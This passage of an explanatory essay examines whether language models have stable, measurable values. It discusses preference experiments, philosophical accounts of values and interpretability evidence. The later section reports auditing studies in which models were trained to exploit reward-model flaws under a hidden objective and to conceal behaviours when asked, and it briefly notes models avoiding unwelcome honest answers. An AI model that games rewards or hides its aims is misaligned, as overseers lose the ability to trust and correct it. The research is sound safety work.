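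When the models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many of them rarely chose an action. A value that appeared in only one decisive comparison would have a win rate of either 0% or 100%. The low correlations in this version therefore show that a forced choice can produce a complete ranking from a model that would mostly stay neutral if it could. They are not evidence that the models act against their stated values.

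Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it moved them further away. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes a different test of whether stated preferences affect behaviour. For seven models, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use these preferences to motivate the models to perform better, but found no reliable effect.

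### Choosing a task and then doing it

Choices in dilemmas are still hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues argue that a choice reveals a preference only if it has consequences. They therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks that the models chose. Economists similarly pay people in experiments according to their choices, so that answering carelessly costs them money. It is less clear that a model loses anything by doing a task, but its choice at least determines what it does next.

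In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the answers would be equally long. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. In the third, they chose between work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate ranked lowest.

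Models from different companies had similar preferences. For types of question, the median correlation between two models was 0.79. For work sectors it was about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. But this agreement doesn't show that preferences are stable across contexts, because the models could all change their preferences in the same way when the context changes.

In part of the experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a preference carries over. They let the models write whatever they liked, then created questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from the website Quora. This suggests that a preference expressed in free writing also affects which question a model chooses. However, language models helped create those questions, and the models preferred well-written questions in general, so style may account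 for some of the difference.

Other changes of context had larger effects. When the models could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they also had a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, neither of which an observer would have expected from the essays alone.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, which supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding about coherence. For work tasks, though, the link between capability and fewer cycles was no longer significant once they excluded models that strongly favoured one position.

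### Which preferences are stable?

Much of the evidence could be explained if changing the context shifts utilities by only a limited amount. Suppose a new task can raise or lower the utility of any outcome by at most 0.3. Two outcomes more than 0.6 apart will then keep their order, while closer ones may swap. This would explain why a model always prefers curing a disease to nuclear war but changes its ranking of lives in different regions. It would also explain why exchange rates are less stable than rankings, since exchange rates depend on the size of each gap in utility as well as its direction.

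| Measurement | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of outcomes | wording, language or unrelated text | mostly stable |
| Broad ranking of outcomes | task | mostly stable |
| Ranking of similar outcomes or countries | task | often changes |
| Ratios of utilities | task | change substantially |
| Dollar values | form of the question | often inconsistent, but seldom reverse a choice |
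| Ranking of abstract values | from statements to dilemmas | depends on whether the model may be neutral |

The limit of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a different kind of context could have a larger effect. For example, instructions to play a character can change a model's answers completely. Mazeika and colleagues used such instructions to simulate politicians, and the utilities of two opposing simulated politicians had a correlation of only 0.13.

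### Changing values, noise or a different question

Noise explains little of the instability. Changing the task affected the country rankings much more than rephrasing or random sampling did, and Ford and colleagues compared averages of repeated answers, which reduces random variation. It is harder to tell whether the context changes the model's values or its interpretation of the question.

When a model's choices vary between contexts, a constant preference is sometimes clearly the better explanation. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave models research papers with equivalent content, attributed to different journals and conferences. The models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. A constant preference for sources that suit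 the subject would produce both figures.

A change in what the model recognises can also look like a change in preference. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when Khan and colleagues gave its name, but only 53% when they gave its account name on X. The model probably didn't connect the account with the organisation, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a change in preference.

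The same ambiguity affects the experiments with different writing tasks. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects Reddit users to like, and a model writing a video script has to write in the voice of the person who will read it aloud. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

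To find out why a model's choices vary between contexts, researchers could ask it separately what each audience would prefer, then check whether its choices follow those predictions. They could also keep the consequences the same in every context, for example by making the model carry out whichever option it chose. If its choices then stopped varying, it had probably been interpreting the original questions differently in each context. If they kept varying, a change in values would become more plausible, though the context might still be affecting its beliefs about the options.

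A developer who only wants to predict a model's behaviour may not need to know its cause. If a model gives different advice when it writes news articles, readers will receive that advice whether the model has changed its values or is guessing what an editor wants. The cause matters more for predicting how the model will behave in a new context. A model that guesses what its audience wants should change its answers when the audience changes, even if the task stays the same.

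### Predicting a context that nobody has tested

Trhlik and colleagues could summarise a model's choices in all five contexts by fitting a separate utility function in each. Each function can predict choices between other pairs of the same outcomes in its own context, but none determines what the model would choose in a new context, such as drafting a legal document. A single function that treats each outcome in each context as a separate option would fit just as well, but it would have no values for the new context either. Ford and colleagues similarly note that even if one set of dollar values had fitted every answer in their test, this would not have shown that those values applied to new items or prompts.

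If a preference holds in all five contexts tested, how confident we can be that it will hold in a sixth depends on how the researchers chose the five. Suppose they drew them at random from everything people use the model for, and the preference reverses in 20% of those uses. The preference would still hold in all five contexts with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be 95% confident that a preference reverses in fewer than 1% of uses, they would need about 300 random contexts with no reversals.

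Trhlik and colleagues instead chose contexts that differ in formality, audience and point of view. This is a good way to find instability, but it doesn't show how often a preference would reverse in ordinary use. Random sampling, though, would probably miss a rare trigger like the one that made some models write insecure code. It also covers only how people use the model now, and they may later give it new kinds of tasks.

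Researchers could test more directly whether preferences carry over by leaving out one context at a time. They could use four of the tasks to describe how a model's utilities depend on formality and audience, predict its choices in the fifth from that description, and compare the result with a prediction from a simple average of the four. Success would support using the same description for other writing tasks with similar features. Researchers would learn much less about a model that works alone for hours with access to a computer.

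## Is there more to an optimiser's values than what it would do?

Suppose researchers could run copies of a language model through every possible task, audience and history, and record every output. People disagree about whether the researchers would then have anything left to learn about the model's values. Economists and philosophers have long had the same disagreement about people. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a summary of choices. Interpretivists hold that an agent's values are whatever best makes sense of everything it would do. Mentalists hold that values are inner states that cause choices.

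### A summary of choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) against neuroeconomists, who use brain measurements to test economic theories. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List find three claims in the essay: that only evidence about choices can test an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

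If the second claim is right, whether an agent is unbounded or peaked depends only on what it would take from menus like {8, 15}, and a complete record shows that. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-and-reward pairs, which all produce the same policy, would be different ways of writing the same fact. The only obstacle to learning an agent's values would be an incomplete record.

Dietrich and List point out that choices between lotteries don't determine the zero or the unit of the utility scale, and few economists think any particular zero or unit is the correct one. A behaviourist takes the same view of every difference that can't affect choices.

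*A Verdict on Mindless Economics* agrees with Gul and Pesendorfer that findings about one subject can't contradict claims about another. A study of cats, for instance, can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. A brain scan can therefore refute an economic theory only if the theory is about more than choices.

Dietrich and List argue that economic theories are about more than people's choices. An archaeologist's evidence is pots and other remains, but her theory is about how people lived. Physicists see only the traces that electrons leave, yet believe in electrons. The available evidence also grows, as it did when microscopes improved. So even if choices were the only evidence economists had, their theories could still be about something else.

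These comparisons show only that preferences could be real inner states. Dietrich and List's test for whether something is real is whether it must exist for our best theories to be true. Whether preferences pass depends on how theories that include them compare with rival theories, and Dietrich and List leave open whether the best theory will involve maximisation at all. For example, a tenant who takes the first acceptable flat may have no inner ranking of flats.

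Behaviourism is harder to accept when someone wants to help the agent. Gul and Pesendorfer count an option as better for a person if she would choose it. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, imagines a black box containing a machine that selects x when y is also available. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition, x is better for the machine. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus, and a machine could store what a particular woman would choose from each, so that its choices from these menus matched hers. A strict behaviourist must either say that the machine is better off when it gets x or use evidence other than choices to distinguish the machine from the woman.

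Schipper also proves that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given set of axioms. He presents this as a limit on evidence from choices, but the procedure in his proof receives the machine's whole program, so the theorem limits what can be learned from reading a program as much as from watching what it does. The proof relies on the fact that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. But if an observer knows that a machine answers every menu within a second, testing all 1,023 menus takes at most about 17 minutes.

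### The best interpretation

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposed that an interpreter should, among other things, credit Karl with beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does, and that someone with his life history could sensibly have. Donald Davidson also thought that an interpreter has to treat people as largely rational. Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction, holding that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent.

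An interpretivist thinks some of the planner-and-reward pairs are better than others. If an agent takes the largest number, we could say that it dislikes large numbers and always takes the worst option, but then it would have no good reason for its choice. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that an observer needs normative assumptions, such as that people are roughly rational. An interpretivist can agree, but sees those assumptions as part of what it means to have values. On this view, if the record is complete and the standards for interpretation are right, the best interpretation can't be false.

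Even a complete record of what an optimiser would do might fit two interpretations of its values equally well. Suppose a smoker would take a pill to end her craving if someone offered it in the morning, but would always refuse it in the evening. She may want to quit but lose control each evening, or she may want to smoke but feel a passing guilt each morning. If everything else she would do fits both interpretations equally well, the record doesn't settle which is right.

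Lewis thought that if two perfect solutions seemed possible, we must have overlooked a constraint. Davidson compared different acceptable interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could really conflict, with no further fact to settle which was right. Davidson's comparison is reassuring if the tied interpretations give us reason to offer the same help. In the smoker's case they don't, since one is a reason to keep cigarettes away from her in the evening and the other is a reason to leave her alone.

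### Inner states that cause choices

In an example from Dietrich and List, a man leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office doesn't. A mentalist takes this explanation literally, holding that the desire and the belief are real and together cause the trip. The philosopher Daniel Hausman is also a mentalist, but he considers beliefs and desires part of everyday reality, like tables and chairs, and rejects the comparison with electrons. Dietrich and List reply that this won't convince a sceptic, because we can't observe desires directly.

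If values are inner causes, two agents could behave identically in every context and still want different things. Suppose the peaked agent chooses between piles of coins. Another agent wants as many coins as possible but miscounts every pile of more than 10, so that 15 coins look like 5. If nothing could ever correct the miscounting, the two agents would make the same choice every time. A mentalist would say that when both take 8 coins over 15, the peaked agent gets what it wants and the miscounting agent makes a mistake.

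| Position | What values are | What a complete record of behaviour leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | a summary of choices | nothing |
| Interpretivist | whatever makes best sense of what the agent would do | ties between equally good interpretations |
| Mentalist | inner states that cause choices | which of the possible causes the agent has |

The positions overlap more than the table suggests. Davidson thought that a person's reasons cause her actions, and Lewis's interpreter knows the physical facts about Karl's brain as well as his behaviour. Everyone who works from a real record also has to extrapolate from it. Mentalism adds a difficulty, but it also gives us a reason to look for evidence inside the agent, where the states that will cause its future choices may already exist.

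### Are there true values to miss?

Charlie Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values for an observer to find. He makes the case in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts that began in 2021 and ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*. A person is a physical system, and to describe that system as having values, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, which of her actions are mistakes, and what to do when she says different things at different times. Reasonable observers can decide differently and so infer different values. Steiner thinks this would be true even if the observers knew the exact state of his brain.

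*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences and that some of their values have no common scale. If so, a person may have no complete ranking of her options before somebody asks her to choose.

Steiner doesn't conclude that people value nothing. He compares a preference to the ideal gas law, which predicts how gases behave under ordinary conditions even though it isn't a fundamental law of physics. He calls a preference *competent* if attributing it to a person predicts a lot about her without making the model of her much more complicated. Preferring two bananas to one is competent if it helps to explain what she does in many situations. It is less competent if her answer depends on the wording of the question or on which arguments about bananas she read first. A less competent preference can still be important, since people can care deeply about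 things they are confused about.

This lets Steiner explain Goodhart's law without appealing to true values. In one of his examples, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to tear rubbish into smaller pieces. Any sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool, so we can say that the reward failed without knowing everything they valued. In general, instead of comparing a proxy with the true goal, he compares one model of a person with other reasonable models. Optimisation does harm when it satisfies one model and violates the rest.

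A preference also has a limited *domain of validity*, which Steiner suggests thinking of as the conditions under which reasonable models roughly agree about what the person prefers. He recommends caution about leaving it. Suppose ten models of a diner all give an ordinary dinner a score of 6. Nine of them give a strange new dish 2, and the tenth gives it 1,000, so its average score is 101.8. If the models were equally likely guesses about one hidden truth, a helper who maximised the expected score would serve the new dish. If no model is uniquely true, the helper can treat the disagreement as a warning, give the low scores more weight and serve the ordinary dinner.

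Someone who believes in true values could reach the same decision, because an extreme estimate is likely to contain an extreme error. So the case for caution doesn't depend on Steiner's view of values. Caution helps little if every available option is outside the domain, which may happen when a new technology changes how everyone lives.

Critics can accept everything Steiner says about inference and still reject his conclusion. Two medical tests may disagree about an illness the patient really has, and having to choose a test doesn't make the illness a matter of interpretation. If there were no fact about what a person wants, it would also be hard to explain what an assistant gets wrong when it ignores her wishes.

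Steiner can answer that such an assistant violates nearly every reasonable model of her. But somebody has to decide which models are reasonable. He thinks people's preferences about how others should interpret them should guide that decision, and an observer has to infer those preferences too. He admits that the account refers to itself but thinks that is acceptable.

The critics argue persuasively that there are many particular facts about what people want, such as the fact that the dolphin trainers wanted a clean pool. Dietrich and List add that psychology describes people at a higher level than neuroscience, so failing to find a utility function among someone's neurons wouldn't show that she has no preferences. But these points don't show that a person has a set of values covering every possible context. The altruist who becomes an egoist if she reads a certain novel first is better evidence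 for Steiner's view than a disagreement between observers, because she reaches both altruism and egoism through her own reflection.

His argument applies less directly to software. If a programmer wrote the unbounded agent with an explicit utility function, there would be a plain fact about what it maximises. A trained neural network may contain no such explicit function, but researchers can examine its workings in far more detail than a person's.

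### What looking inside can add

Suppose an observer who has seen the agent choose only from menus of numbers up to 10 reads its program. The program replaces any number x above 10 with 20 − x before comparing the options. The observer now knows that this is the peaked agent and can predict that it will take 8 from {8, 15}. Internal evidence can therefore help predict choices from unseen menus, whatever values turn out to be. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this use, since they allow other evidence to suggest a theory as long as choices then test it.

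A neural network doesn't contain instructions that people can read so easily. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover such a system's aim. The researchers first trained a language model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that this second stage hadn't rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

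Four teams that didn't know about this aim then investigated the model. Three could study its internal workings and its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed. Only one team had to rely on the model's answers alone, so the comparison is also weak evidence about what tests of behaviour can achieve.

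*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tried the idea on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours and didn't disclose it when asked. An AI investigator tried to find the behaviours using different sets of tools. Some tools for examining internal workings helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model. Its success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. In both studies, the researchers had put the hidden aim or behaviour there themselves, so they could check the investigators' answers in a way that nobody can for an ordinary model.

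Internal evidence also needs interpretation. One tool in the 2025 study, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns. Researchers usually name a pattern after the kind of text that activates it. If a pattern is active whenever a text mentions reward models, the network probably represents them somehow, but this doesn't show whether the network aims to please them, aims to avoid them or merely recognises the topic.

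The name may also be wrong in new contexts. Suppose an observer finds a quantity inside an agent that equals x whenever the agent considers a number x up to 10. The observer might name it "the size of the number". But the peaked agent's utility for x has the same values in that range, and at 15 it is 5. To tell which quantity it is, the observer must work out how the agent calculates it or measure it for a number above 10. Measuring it for 15 is a new test, though safer than letting the agent act on the result.

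Interventions can show whether such a quantity affects choices. Suppose an agent choosing from {3, 7} has internal scores of 3 and 7 for the two options. The observer changes the second score to 2 and leaves the menu alone. If the agent now takes 3, the scores help cause its choice. If it still takes 7, they may not affect it.

This kind of evidence can exclude some of the degenerate explanations that fit every record of behaviour. In one, the planner takes the largest number whatever the reward. That is a poor description of how the agent works if changing the scores changes the choice. In another, the agent perfectly maximises a reward for doing whatever it in fact does. To use that reward, the agent would have to work out its choice before scoring the options, so an agent that calculates the scores first, from the numbers alone, isn't using it. Both arguments assume that a reward should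 correspond to something the agent calculates, which a mentalist has reason to accept but a strict behaviourist doesn't.

The explanation that reverses both the reward and the planner is harder to exclude. An agent might give each number x a score of −x and take the option with the lowest score. It could like large numbers and treat the score as a cost, or it could dislike them and always take the option it likes least. Engineers often write a goal as a cost to minimise, so the minus sign doesn't show which is true. It would help to know how else the agent uses the score. If it learns to repeat whatever led to a low score, low scores play the role that rewards normally play. To conclude that the agent likes large numbers, the observer still has to assume that anything playing this role is a reward.

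Different parts of a system can also point to different values, as the policy and the estimates of future reward did in the CoinRun experiments. The policy determined what the agent did, and the estimates had guided its training. Measuring both more precisely wouldn't settle which represents what the agent valued.
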